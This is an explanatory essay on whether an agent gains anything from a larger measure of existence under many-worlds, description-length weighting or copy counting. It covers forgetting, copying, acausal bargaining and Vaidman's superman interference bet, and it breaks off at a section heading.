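# Does a Higher Measure of Existence Benefit an Agent?

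## What a measure of existence is, and why anyone would want more

A measure of existence is a weight that a theory gives to a world, or to an agent's occurrences in it. The notion comes up when a theory implies that more than one version of a person exists. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, a person who makes a measurement with two possible results has two successors, each of whom has seen one result. Other theories place versions of a person in distant regions of an infinite universe, or in every universe that a computer program could generate. These versions can have different weights. Physicists and philosophers have mostly used the weights to work out what a person should expect to observe and how to compare the consequences of a choice. Whether an agent benefits from having a larger weight is a separate question.

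It came up in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. The author of *Are You More Real If You're Really Forgetful* asked whether a person exists in every world consistent with what they perceive and remember, including worlds that differ only by one photon in the room. If so, the author suggested, people could gain "reality-fluid", an informal name for measure, by forgetting things. One commenter replied by asking what the point of being "more real" would be, and considered four motives:

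- a better position in acausal bargaining, meaning bargaining between agents who cannot contact each other;
- less vulnerability to catastrophes;
- having one's values "optimized harder", so that more of what one wants comes about;
- valuing realness terminally, that is, wanting to exist more for its own sake.

The commenter considered all of these except the last "rather weak as far as motivations go". As a testable claim, this means a higher measure brings an agent little that it wants for other reasons, so anyone who wants more measure must mainly want to exist more. Dismissing each motive requires a separate argument, since the physics of survival has little to do with the theory of bargaining. The claim also needs a fixed definition of "measure", because the word is used for at least three different quantities.

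### Three kinds of weight

The most precise definition of a measure of existence comes from quantum mechanics. Under the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, the universe has a single quantum state, which is a sum of terms that each describe one world (or branch). Each term has a number αᵢ, called its amplitude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), Lev Vaidman defines the measure of existence of world i as the squared magnitude of its amplitude, μᵢ = |αᵢ|². The measures of all the worlds add up to 1. A person's own measure is the sum of the measures of all the worlds in which that person exists.

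Vaidman, in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, describes a neutron meeting a beam splitter, a device with two exits, with a detector behind each. Suppose the splitter favours one exit by 90 to 10. The amplitudes for the two exits then have magnitudes of about 0.32 and 0.95, whose squares are 0.1 and 0.9. If the world had measure μ when the neutron arrived, one detector has afterwards clicked in a world of measure 0.1μ, and the other in a world of measure 0.9μ. The experimenter has one successor in each world. Both are complete people, but one lives in a world with nine times the measure. Vaidman writes that a believer in many worlds will bet on the two detectors at 1:9, exactly as they would if they thought that only one result occurs, at random.

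A second kind of weight applies to whole universes and depends on how briefly a computer program can describe them. The best-known version is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki credits the first proposal to Wei Dai, who posted it to the everything-list mailing list. LessWrong's *UDASSA* quotes Hal Finney, who called it a "model of the multiverse and conscious entities considered as informational structures". In UDASSA, every universe that some program can generate exists. A program L bits long has the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight. Since one universe may contain many observers, the program must also locate the particular observer within its output, and the bits that do this count towards L.

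If a 500-bit program can specify and locate one observer, and another observer needs 503 bits, their weights are 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁵⁰³, so the first has 2³ = 8 times the measure of the second. The ratio is the same whether the three extra bits describe more complicated laws of nature or a location that is harder to specify. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even with infinitely many universes.

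The factor of eight depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can alter lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number may well be larger than three. The scheme guarantees only that its disagreement with any rival way of assigning weights has a limit, and that this limit depends solely on how complicated the rival is. LessWrong's page on the subject calls the distribution universal in this sense. Roughly, a rival rule that takes k bits to state cannot give any observer more than 2ᵏ times the weight that UDASSA gives. Large differences in length are therefore meaningful in any reasonable language, but a difference of three bits may not be.

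The third kind of weight is a plain count of copies. Suppose a machine makes four identical copies of a sleeping person and puts three in red rooms and one in a blue room. If every copy counts once, the measure in red rooms is three times that in the blue room, and a copy who wakes with closed eyes might reasonably give red a probability of 3/4. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many copies in rooms of each colour, and the ratio has no obvious value. Elias Schmied (2026), in *PSA*, asks whether one needs a special measure even then. Perhaps one could add up the infinitely many occurrences and normalise the result, using a notion of infinity on which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. That would help only if there were an agreed way to compare such sums, and the comparison may depend on the order in which one counts the regions of the universe.

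All three weights are additive, so two separate worlds or copies together have the sum of their weights. All three are used to settle how much each instance of an agent should count in a prediction or a decision. Nobody can feel any of them. Vaidman remarks that he would feel the same weight and see the same brightness however tiny his measure of existence might be. Likewise, a person in one of three red rooms notices nothing that a solitary copy would not.

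The number of branches and their measure can give different ratios. In the neutron experiment there is one successor on each branch, so the count is 1:1, while the squared amplitudes are 1:9. If the experimenter on the heavier branch makes a further measurement with nine equally weighted results, there are ten worlds of measure 0.1μ, nine of them descended from the heavier branch, and the two ratios match. Vaidman uses a similar step to argue that if probability depends on measure at all, it must be proportional to measure. But the experimenter on the lighter branch can make the same additional measurement, which makes the count even again and leaves the total measures at 0.1μ and 0.9μ. A count of branches thus depends on how often people make measurements. Vaidman accepts that nobody has rigorously defined the number of worlds, but he does not see this as a problem, because the number is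 not a physical parameter of the theory.

Counting can also conflict with description length. If three copies live in a universe whose program is three bits longer, and each is as easy to locate as a single copy in the simpler universe, together they have 3 × 1/8 = 3/8 of the single copy's weight. Whether description length agrees with quantum measure depends on how the program picks out a branch. If it uses one bit to choose between the two detectors, the two successors in the neutron experiment get equal weight. If it uses a code matched to the quantum probabilities, then over a long run of such splits the less probable result takes about 3.3 bits each time and the more probable one about 0.15, which restores the ratio of 1:9.

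An agent can therefore gain measure in one sense but not in another. If it copies itself in a laboratory, the number of copies rises, but the squared amplitude of the branch that contains the laboratory doesn't change.

### Absolute and relative measure

A world's absolute measure is the number μ itself. Its relative measure is its share of some stated total, such as the measure of the world from which it split. After twenty even two-way splits, a branch has about a millionth of the absolute measure it started from, but still half the measure of the world it last split from. The person living on it has noticed no loss. Vaidman uses the example of a neutron, whose mass, spin and other physical parameters are all independent of its measure, so that a neutron with a tiny measure moves exactly as one with measure 1. The probabilities at each split depend on the ratio μᵢ/μ.

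Splitting preserves total measure, so after the twenty splits the measures of the roughly one million branches still add up to the original μ. If a person survives on all of them, that person's total is unchanged, and ordinary splitting cannot raise it. The distribution of that total among better and worse outcomes can change, and so can the part of it on which the person is still alive.

Anyone who wants "more measure" has to specify whether they want a larger absolute total or a larger share relative to everyone else. A disaster that kills everybody on half of the branches, by measure, halves each person's absolute total but leaves their relative shares unchanged. A disaster that kills only one person on those branches lowers both that person's total and their share. Arguments about bargaining mostly concern shares, whereas a wish simply to exist more seems to concern the absolute total.

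### More of a world, or a more real world

The LessWrong question asks about being "more real", a phrase that combines how much of a world there is with how real it is. Vaidman separates the two. He writes that when an experimenter learns that the neutron is in one detector, the measures of the two worlds may differ, so that "in some sense, there is 'more' of one world than of the other". He argues that the experimenter still should not conclude that one world is more real, because people have no reason to believe that their own world has the largest measure, yet it is as real as anything can be. He counts a world of measure zero as nonexistent, but on his account all worlds with measure above zero are equally real.

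By contrast, the physicist Don Page, whose theory gives weights to conscious experiences, writes that experiences with greater weights "exist in some sense more" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is unclear how much of this disagreement is about the world and how much is about the word "exist", since Page and Vaidman both tie the weights to the same quantum state and neither claims that a greater weight makes an experience more vivid. An analogy with time, which Vaidman says is common in this literature, favours Vaidman's wording, because we don't call a long afternoon more real than a short one, even though it contains more time.

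This distinction makes the original question somewhat less appealing. Being "less real" sounds like a misfortune, but having less of something one cannot perceive does not obviously sound like one. The four motives still apply after the change of wording, but anyone who appeals to them now has to explain why a greater quantity would be worth having. Vaidman accepts that a person's present measure ought to affect their conduct in one situation, a bet against a being who can make whole worlds interfere with one another.

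### Theories in dispute

All of this depends on theories that many experts reject. Vaidman concedes in *Ontology of the Wave Function and the Many-Worlds Interpretation* that physicists are far from consensus about what quantum theory means. In collapse theories, a measurement leaves only one result, and the squared amplitude of the other was only the probability that it would happen. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles have definite positions, and only those positions correspond to what people experience. On either account, an experimenter who sees one detector click has no twin who saw the other click.

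Even people who accept many worlds disagree about the status of the measure. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, describes two difficulties. First, every outcome occurs, so it is hard to see what anyone could be uncertain about. Second, it is hard to justify the square of the amplitude, rather than some other function of it, from the rest of the theory. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to derive the squared-amplitude rule from principles of rational choice. Critics first objected that the derivation was circular and later attacked its assumptions about rationality. Ridley considers the existing solutions inadequate and proposes a time-symmetric version of quantum mechanics instead. If a rational agent has no reason to base its expectations on the measure, it presumably has even less reason to want a higher one.

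UDASSA rests on the much bolder premise that every universe a program can generate exists, and Dai later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory. Counting copies requires only that a sufficiently exact duplicate counts as an instance of the same agent, which could be true even in a single, finite universe. Because the three notions rest on different premises, an advantage that depends on the number of copies could exist even if the many-worlds interpretation is false.

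### Terms from decision theory

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When a choice leads to several outcomes, the usual rule is to multiply each outcome's utility by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the experimenter with the 10/90 splitter can take either a prize worth 50 on the lighter branch and 5 on the heavier one, or a prize worth 8 on both. The uneven prize is better, because 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, which is more than 8. If both branches had a thousandth of their measure, the totals would be 0.0095 and 0.008, and the choice would be the same. Only relative measure therefore affects an ordinary decision. This is some evidence for the commenter's scepticism, but it does not cover choices that change how much measure an agent has. The commenter also used a utility function to describe a person's instances across nearby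 universes, some of them researchers, others artists or investors. Instance i has the utility function U + αᵢ, where U is common to all the instances and αᵢ is specific to that one (αᵢ is unrelated to quantum amplitudes).

An agent values something instrumentally if it wants it for what it brings, and terminally if it wants it for its own sake. Most people want money instrumentally and want to be free of pain terminally. Measure would be instrumentally valuable if having more of it brought safety from catastrophe, harder pursuit of one's values or a stronger bargaining position, and whether it brings any of these is a question of fact. A terminal desire for measure does not depend on such facts, though one can still ask whether it is consistent with the agent's other desires and whether the agent would keep it after reflection. It also differs from caring about one's successors in proportion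 to their measure, as Vaidman thinks believers in many worlds do, because an agent can divide its concern that way without wanting the total measure to be larger.

A correlated decision is a choice that settles what every instance running the same decision procedure does. Two calculators of the same model, given the same sum, show the same answer although neither affects the other. Suppose two exact copies of a person are in identical rooms, and each can either keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Whatever the other copy does, keeping the dollar leaves a person $1 richer than sending would. But the copies reason identically, so either both keep and have $1 each, or both send and have $3 each. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, recommends keeping the dollar. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend sending, because they include what the choice implies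 about the other copy. On these last two theories, the number of an agent's instances has some practical relevance, since one piece of reasoning determines what all of them do.

Acausal trade applies similar reasoning to agents who are not copies and who want different things. Imagine two civilisations in universes that can never exchange a signal. The builders want forests to exist anywhere, but only monuments are easy to make in their universe. The planters want monuments to exist anywhere, but only forests are easy to grow in theirs. Suppose the builders can work out that the planters will grow forests only if they predict that the builders will put up monuments. The builders then have a reason to put them up. The planters can reason in the same way, and each civilisation gets more of what it wants than it could have produced alone. Both must care about places they will never see, predict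 each other well, and act on the prediction. If both weight universes by the same measure, a forest in a universe with eight times the measure is worth eight times as much to the builders. Measure therefore plays a more direct role in bargaining than in the other two instrumental motives.

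## Ways an agent might gain measure

The four motives can guide an agent's conduct only if the agent can raise its measure. The four candidate methods are avoiding death, making copies, becoming simpler to specify, and forgetting. Whether a method works depends on which kind of weight one means, and for quantum branches there is a limit that no method can overcome.

Vaidman (2014), in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, writes that a world's measure of existence cannot change unless the world splits, and that the resulting worlds then have the same total measure as the original. His example is a particle whose wave function consists of three identical packets, at places A, B and C, each with an amplitude of 1/√3 and therefore a measure of 1/3. If the packet at B divides in two, each half has an amplitude of 1/√6 and a measure of 1/6, so the total is still 1/3. If the packet at C divides in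 three, each part has an amplitude of 1/3 and a measure of 1/9, which again add up to 1/3. Recombining packets also leaves the total unchanged. When B and C meet at a beam splitter and leave it as one packet, its amplitude is √(2/3) and its measure is 2/3, the sum of their measures. The measure at A stays at 1/3 in every case. Vaidman argues that the probability of finding the particle at A must also stay the same, because otherwise someone could send signals faster than light by manipulating B and C.

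This follows from the Schrödinger equation, which keeps the sum of all the squared magnitudes fixed. An agent's actions are physical processes that obey the same equation, so they cannot add to the total, but they can affect how much of the total contains the agent.

### Staying alive

Dying on some branches reduces a person's measure. Suppose someone faces a 2 per cent risk of death each year from events that split the world. After twenty years they keep about 67 per cent of their original measure. Halving the yearly risk raises this to about 82 per cent, which is more than they would otherwise have had but less than they have today. Even a person who escaped every danger would only keep the measure they started with. The calculation doesn't apply to risks that only reflect ignorance. If a tumour is already growing on nearly every branch that descends from this morning, a patient's uncertainty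 about it does not mean that many of their successors are healthy.

An agent's death on one branch does not increase the measure of the other branches. In *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026), the probability of a result belongs to the physical record of it and does not depend on whether any observer exists to read it. A device that kills its user on one of two equal branches thus leaves the other branch at half the original measure. Believers in quantum immortality hold that the user should still expect to survive, but that is a separate question.

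### Making copies

Vaidman imagines a machine that turns one sleeping person into two, with identical bodies and memories. One wakes at home and the other in a different city. The machine does not split the world, so copying leaves the total measure of the worlds that contain the person unchanged, but it doubles the total if each copy is counted separately and weighted by the measure of their world.

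Vaidman's solution to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle uses the second kind of sum. Beauty wakes only on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory on Tuesday of having woken before. If the coin is quantum, each of the three awakenings happens in a world of measure 1/2. Vaidman divides the measure of the heads awakening by the sum of all three, so Beauty should give heads a probability of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. The two tails awakenings belong to the same world, but both count in full, so the sum of 3/2 is larger than the total measure of the worlds. This is possible because conservation limits the measure of worlds, not how many times a person occurs in one.

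It is much less clear that extra copies should affect what anyone believes. Jones and Müller (2024, revised June 2026), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, work out what happens if every copy counts equally. Someone puts two people, Freya and Wigner, to sleep, copies them many times and places one pair in each of many identical laboratories. They then toss a fair coin in each laboratory and, if it lands heads, make one more copy of Freya there but not of Wigner. Out of 100 laboratories, about 50 show heads and contain 100 Freyas, while the other 50 contain only 50. A Freya who wakes should therefore give tails a probability of 1/3, whereas a Wigner should give it 1/2. If every copy buys a ticket that costs 66 cents and pays a dollar on heads, the Freyas gain $1 in total and the Wigners lose $16.

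An outcome with probability pᵢ that leaves mᵢ copies of Freya gets a weight proportional to mᵢpᵢ. Jones and Müller extend this to a single laboratory by assuming that Freya's predictions should not change when she learns which of the identical laboratories she is in. If heads produces 99 Freyas and tails leaves one, she is 99 per cent sure of heads, while Wigner gives it 50 per cent, although they know the same facts about the coin. Jones and Müller prove that three assumptions cannot all be true: that copies count equally (a principle of the philosopher Adam Elga), that learning which laboratory she is in is irrelevant to Freya's predictions, and that a person can adopt the near-certainty of someone equally well informed who reasons with the same theory.

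Other work gives copies less influence. In *The Future-Record Model*, the number of observers in an outcome does not multiply its quantum probability, though the model leaves open how an agent should value outcomes with different numbers of observers. Müller's algorithmic idealism is a more radical theory that takes a person at any moment to be a pattern of information, a "self state", with no fundamental location in an external world. According to *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), the number of physical or computational realisations of a self state does not by itself determine what the person should expect next. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, concludes that nobody should ever bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by random fluctuation with false memories, however many such brains exist. Theories therefore differ on whether it matters that copying increases the number of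 an agent's instances.

### Becoming simpler to specify

Under description-length weighting, an agent cannot shorten the part of the program that describes the laws of its universe, but it might shorten the part that specifies its location. An agent that moves to a place that takes ten fewer bits to specify has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight.

A simpler mind does not necessarily have more weight, because a program that generates the universe and finds the agent needs no extra bits to describe the agent's brain, however complex it is. Simplicity helps directly only when a mind is so small that a program could just print it. A mind that takes 100 bits to write out has a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or more, whatever universe it lives in. Jones and Müller report that estimates of the storage needed to simulate a human brain range from 10⁹ to 10²⁸ bits, so losing a few thousand memories would still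 leave a person's mind far too large for this to help.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion cited Pereira's *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reaches the opposite conclusion, that complex agents are more probable. Other animals vastly outnumber humans, so a human who reasons as if randomly sampled from all conscious beings should be surprised not to be, say, a mouse. Pereira removes the surprise by weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this with saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. He infers that vast artificial minds will probably never exist, because they would account for most experience and we would expect to be among them.

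Pereira's weight measures how much experience a mind has, not the size of a branch or the length of a program. A person who somehow doubled their consciousness would double this weight without changing either of those. *Possibilities for Probabilities* (2017) grants that human brains may be much more efficient than ants' brains at producing experiences, but doubts that high complexity alone is enough to produce a large weight.

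*The Observer Class Hypothesis* (2011) uses a counting argument to favor complex minds. Possible minds a thousand times more complex than a given class vastly outnumber that class, and the same holds at every higher level, without limit. This only compares how many possible minds there are at each level. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so long strings outnumber short ones, but under description-length weighting a typical long string has a correspondingly tiny weight. An agent that becomes more complex would therefore join a larger class without necessarily gaining weight itself.

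### The argument from forgetting

The argument that forgetting raises measure has two premises. The first is that an agent exists in every world consistent with what it perceives and remembers. The second is that a detail the agent has erased no longer distinguishes one world from another. If both are true, an agent that erases a detail then exists in a larger set of worlds.

The LessWrong question starts from a universe described by n low-level variables and an agent whose senses register only m coarse ones, with m far smaller than n. Many low-level arrangements then produce exactly the same perceptions, and the post tentatively suggests that the agent exists in all of them. Its example is a chess program whose only input is the players' moves. If the program contained a conscious agent, what reason would that agent have to think it was in our universe rather than another one where chess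 exists?

The next step involves details the agent perceived but completely forgot, rather than details it never perceived. The step after that involves errors of memory. A friend asks someone whether they saw a small red flash a minute ago, and they say they did. There may have been a flash, or they may have invented the memory, and the author asked whether they end up in one kind of world or both. In a later scenario, some branches have 195 internationally recognised countries and others have 194, and the difference has left traces throughout a person's memory. Until the person searches for those traces, however, their perceptions and present thoughts might fit either number. The author wondered whether the person splits only when they start to look, and merges again when they turn to something else.

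The countries example depends on leaving stored memories out of the agent's state, which is hard to justify because a memory is part of a brain even when its owner isn't recalling it. Leaving them out also makes the class of matching agents very wide, because it would include strangers who happen not to be thinking of their names. The author considered confining identity to personality and formative memories. Under that rule, a version of you with no memory of the red flash is still you, but a mind that remembers being called Cass is not.

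This rule removes the gain from forgetting the flash. Suppose the flash happened on branches with 30 per cent of the measure. If personality and formative memories make the agent, it exists on all the branches both before and after it forgets. If its exact state makes the agent, the one who remembers the flash has 30 per cent and the one who has forgotten it has 100 per cent. But then every new memory ends one agent and begins another, so it is hard to say who has gained anything. Under either rule, every branch has the same measure as before.

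The first premise has serious support. *Law without law* (2017) holds that "observers are their observer states", and that it makes no sense for Bob to ask whether he is really Bob or a Boltzmann brain in the same state. But it is hard to know what to include in the class of observers who cannot tell themselves apart. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that this class may be "distressingly large", possibly extending to mathematical functions, and offers no clear criterion for excluding the strange ones. Without a criterion, nobody can say how much measure the class has before or after a lapse of memory.

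The second premise faces an objection about side effects. The author imagined two branches that differ in whether a dog ran across a yard. A commenter replied that a dog changes the weather, because the atmosphere magnifies tiny disturbances, and the weather changes what people perceive. The author suggested in response that a cat and a bird five kilometres away might have had the same effect, so the agent still could not tell whether the dog had run. Another commenter observed that good memories help creatures survive and reproduce. If so, a forgetful agent might die more often and lose whatever measure it gained by matching more worlds.

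### One hundred prisoners

A commenter tested the argument with a thought experiment. A hundred copies of a person sit in separate prison cells, and a guard warns one of them that he will be shot tomorrow. The guard offers to erase his memory of the warning. The prisoner accepts, reasoning that he will then be in the same state as the other 99 and have a 99 per cent chance of surviving, but he is still shot the next day.

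After the erasure, 1/100 may well be the right probability of death for the prisoner to hold. If the other 99 could tell beforehand that they were safe, the probabilities across the cells were 1 for the prisoner and 0 for everyone else. Afterwards they are 1/100 for each, and the total is still 1. Erasure changes what the prisoner can know, but one copy dies either way.

One reply accepted that amnesia saves nobody but denied that the prisoner had even rolled the dice again, because there is no specific prisoner and the person is all hundred at once. Another reply was that the case misdescribes the proposal. Which prisoner will die doesn't depend on anyone's memory, whereas the original question was about worlds that differ only in a memory. Another commenter changed the case to include automatic guns above the doors, some loaded with blanks, and a guard who falls asleep and can no longer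 tell which prisoner to inform. The way the guns are loaded then still determines who will die, even though nobody remembers it.

The second reply is correct about the original question, but it makes the proposal much less useful. A bullet or a disease leaves many traces outside the agent's memory. Most details that only memory preserves could not have helped or harmed the agent.

### Curing a disease by forgetting it

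*Magic by forgetting*, another LessWrong post, applies the prisoner's reasoning to illness. A person with a rare disease enters a blank state of mind and forgets having it. Copies in parallel worlds enter the same state, and a thousand of them are healthy for each one that is ill. If the person's current moment of experience is randomly selected from all the identical ones, the chance of emerging with the disease is about 1 in 1,000. The person must also forget having tried the method, and the healthy copies must enter the blank state for other reasons, such as meditation or sleep. According to the post, no observation could show that the method works.

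A critic answered that the expected gain is exactly zero because, in any finite set of worlds, the expected number of ill copies who are cured equals the expected number of healthy copies who fall ill. With three copies, one of them ill, the ill copy has a 2/3 chance of a cure and each of the two healthy copies has a 1/3 chance of becoming ill. The post's author accepted this but asked whether a person who knows they are ill, and doesn't care about their copies, still benefits. The critic replied that equally selfish healthy copies would refuse to take part. The author answered that they take part unknowingly whenever they sleep, and called the practice "parasitic".

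Even the selfish version depends on what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. The post assumes state-based identity, under which any mind in the same state is equally the person. Under path-based identity, the person is whoever descends from the earlier one by the right physical history, so the ill person wakes up ill. The post objects that path-based identity makes the weights depend on the order of copying. If a sleeper splits in two and one of the two splits again, the three people in the morning get weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although no current difference between them explains the unequal weights.

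One critic thought those numbers sounded about right and compared the copies to balls. Suppose you own one of two identical balls and lose track of which. If someone then puts one of them in a bag with a third ball and mixes the two, the ball outside has a 1/2 chance of being yours, and each ball in the bag has a 1/4 chance. Another commenter objected that physical continuity determines which ball is yours, whereas all three people in the morning remember being the sleeper, and no further fact makes one of them "I". On that view, there is no special reason to accept the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or the chance of 0.001.

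Critics also rejected the self-sampling step. One said the method assumes that you are a random sample when you aren't, and reaches an absurd conclusion. According to the post, there are two ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to reject the strong self-sampling assumption, which holds that one should reason as if one's present moment were a random sample of all such moments. The other is to accept path-based identity. Either seems a small concession to make to avoid the cure.

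There is also a limit to how much a person can forget. One commenter described an uploaded mind in a damaged robot that deletes itself, runs empty instructions for a while and then starts a new infant mind. While it runs the empty instructions, the robot matches every other computer doing the same, but the original mind is gone. The author answered that a person could forget one thing and keep the rest. That works only if there is another mind that is almost identical but never had the disease, but an illness usually affects many of a person's thoughts.

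### Glyph beings

One comment in the original discussion, apparently playful, is written as if by a member of an imaginary people. As their universe runs down, some of them reduce themselves to "Glyph Beings", minds so simple that civilisations in many universes would independently think of the same small set of them. Those civilisations create glyph beings in large numbers and let them grow into full people. The commenter's people do the same when they have resources to spare, and they claim to survive the end of their universe this way. They also try to avoid congestion, in which too many people choose glyphs that too few young universes create.

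In the glyph beings' case, unlike the prisoner's, someone makes additional minds, so the number of instances does rise. But the young universes would make their glyph beings whether or not any particular person had shrunk to match one. Shrinking affects only whether those beings count as that person, which again depends on state-based identity. The person also gives up nearly everything they valued or remembered to match, and the commenter was not sure of wanting to do it.

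### Minds that actually merge

The merging discussed so far has only classified minds that remain separate, but Jones and Müller also describe a physical merger. A machine copies Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Each sees the colour. They go back to sleep, the experimenters erase both memories, and a second procedure combines the copies into one Freya, who wakes in another room. She has good reason to consider herself the person who arrived, but it's unclear whether "I was in the green room" is true of her. Jones and Müller argue that classical physics gives her no probability of seeing green, because any value she might choose is consistent with everything an outside observer could record.

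The experiment does not raise anyone's measure. Within a single world, copying raises the number of Freyas from one to two and merging returns it to one, while the squared amplitude of the branch stays the same. Jones and Müller expect such experiments to be feasible for simulated minds long before the quantum versions of the experiments are, because copying and merging should slow a classical simulation by not much more than a factor of a hundred.

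Algorithmic idealism identifies people with their states, but its most developed version rules out merging. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, explain the "bit model", in which a string of bits represents a person's state and each moment adds a 0 or a 1. The state 01 can become 010 or 011, and only 01 can lead to either, so two histories can never arrive at the same state. This assumes that agents forget nothing, an assumption that McQueen and Müller say is only approximately correct in some scenarios and is made mainly for technical reasons. A model that allowed forgetting would still not clearly let an agent gain from merging, because in algorithmic idealism the number of places that realise a state does not by itself set the person's chances.

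In quantum mechanics, branches can merge without a copying machine. Jones and Müller discuss David Deutsch's proposal for an interference experiment on an observer, who could infer afterwards that more than one copy of them had existed and had merged into their present self. The observer may leave a message that they saw a definite result, provided they don't reveal which one. The measures would behave like those of Vaidman's packets at B and C. Two observers on branches of measure 1/3 each would become one observer on a branch of measure 2/3, which is more than either had alone but equal to their total.

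## Whether anything physical depends on the size of a branch

An agent that gained measure would benefit physically only if something in the world depended on how large its branch was. In 1996, Vaidman asked what "advantage" there might be to being in a world with a large measure of existence. He found almost none, since neither physical properties nor experience depend on measure. The relative measures of future branches guide a person's bets, but in his view the measure of the person's current branch matters only if another world can interfere with that branch.

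Vaidman thought this would take technology far beyond ours. Robin Hanson, an economist who also studies physics, has proposed that interference between worlds happens constantly, without anyone arranging it, and destroys the small ones. If he is right, an agent can survive only in a large enough branch.

### Neutrons that meet their twins

Physicists can already make two very small "worlds" interfere. A neutron interferometer sends a neutron through a beam splitter, along two paths with a mirror on each, and into a second beam splitter with a detector behind each exit. Vaidman treats the two paths as two neutron worlds, each of measure 1/2. If the experimenter removes the second splitter, the paths cross and continue to separate detectors. Two ordinary neutrons that met at the crossing would scatter off each other, but the neutrons in the two worlds do not. If the experimenter then blocks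 one path, the detector at the end of the other clicks as often as before. While the two worlds stay separate, the neutron in one has no detectable effect on the neutron in the other.

The second splitter changes this by combining the two paths. If the lower path contributed nothing, a neutron on the upper path would reach either detector with equal probability. In a suitably tuned device, each path contributes an amplitude of 1/2 to the first detector, and these add up to 1. The contributions to the second detector are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so every neutron reaches the first detector.

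The cancellation fails if anything keeps a record of the path. If the neutron carried a trace of which mirror it had hit, the two contributions to the second detector would belong to different states, and that detector would click half the time. To make two human worlds interfere, someone would therefore have to remove every difference between them, including those in memories, notebooks and the positions of air molecules. Vaidman calls such an experiment on human beings astronomically difficult.

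### A bet against a superman

Vaidman imagines that a "superman" with unlimited technology lands on Earth and proves that he can make large objects interfere. For example, he reverses a completed measurement of a neutron, including the experimenter's memory of it, and the neutron returns to its source every time. If measurements collapsed the quantum state, the neutron would return only half the time. The superman also convinces everyone that he keeps his word.

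The superman then offers Vaidman an even bet on a neutron that is about to meet a 10/90 beam splitter, and promises not to touch it. The superman wins if the neutron reaches the detector it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching, and Vaidman wins if it reaches the other. If each stakes a dollar, the bet seems to be worth 80 cents to Vaidman on average.

But suppose Vaidman has done a quantum experiment since the superman landed, and remembers getting a very improbable result. His world is much smaller than the one in which his twin got the expected result, and the superman is present in both. In the larger world, the superman can alter the twin, including his memories, until the twin matches Vaidman exactly, and then send a neutron into that world's splitter from the other side. The two worlds now differ only in the direction from which the neutron arrives, so they interfere at the splitter.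 The superman can make the contributions to the 90 per cent detector cancel, so that Vaidman is certain to lose even though nobody has touched the neutron in his world. Vaidman concludes that he should refuse the bet if his measure is small compared with that of the twins the superman can reach, and accept it if his measure is large.

### How far the superman can shift the odds

Vaidman does not calculate how large a measure this bet requires, but the limit follows from unitarity, the property of the Schrödinger equation that conserves total measure and keeps perfectly distinguishable states distinguishable. Let μ be Vaidman's share of the combined measure of the two worlds, and q the probability of winning that he would calculate if he ignored the other world. The neutron in his world contributes an amplitude √(μq) to the winning detector. Neutrons arriving from the two sides are in distinguishable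 states, so they must also leave the splitter in distinguishable states. A splitter that sends 90 per cent of one side's neutrons to a given detector must therefore send 10 per cent of the other side's neutrons there. The other world can thus contribute an amplitude of at most √((1−μ)(1−q)), and the superman chooses its sign so that it subtracts from the amplitude of Vaidman's world.

The lowest probability he can reach is the square of the difference. It is convenient to write this with two angles, where cos²a = q and tan²f = (1−μ)/μ:

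lowest probability of winning = cos²(a + f)

The probability falls to zero when a + f reaches 90°, and stays at zero for smaller μ because the superman need not use all of the other world. With q = 0.9, a is about 18.4°. At μ = 0.8, f is about 26.6°, so the sum is 45° and the probability is one half.

| Vaidman's share μ | Lowest probability of winning | Average result of a $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
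| 1 | 90% | gains $0.80 |
| 0.9 | 64% | gains $0.28 |
| 0.8 | 50% | breaks even |
| 0.5 | 20% | loses $0.60 |
| 0.1 or less | 0% | loses $1.00 |

If his opponent does his worst, Vaidman should therefore take the bet only if his own share, μ, is above 0.8. In a slightly different context, he writes that a superman can change the probabilities completely when μ is at most 1/2, but only partially when it is larger. This is correct for an even splitter, because the superman can eliminate an outcome of probability q when μ is at most 1 − q. With the 10/90 splitter, the superman can eliminate the 10 per cent outcome at any share up to 0.9, but the 90 per cent outcome only at a share of 0.1 or less.

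This is a real physical effect of present measure, but it is an odd advantage. It depends on Vaidman's share relative to one particular twin, so halving the measure of both worlds would not change it. A small measure also makes Vaidman easier to help. A friendly superman could reverse the sign and make the 90 per cent outcome certain whenever μ was 0.9 or less, but could not help him at μ = 1. A large measure does not protect anyone from the superman in other ways, since he rewrites the memory of the twin in the larger world.

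An agent with a small measure can also decline to bet. In this example, a large measure lets an agent accept a bet that would otherwise be unsafe, and it would be strange to want more measure for this reason alone. The opponent is a superman, and Vaidman says we have no indication that such a being exists. If a collapse theory is true, the superman has no other world to use, and the ordinary odds apply.

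### Mangled worlds

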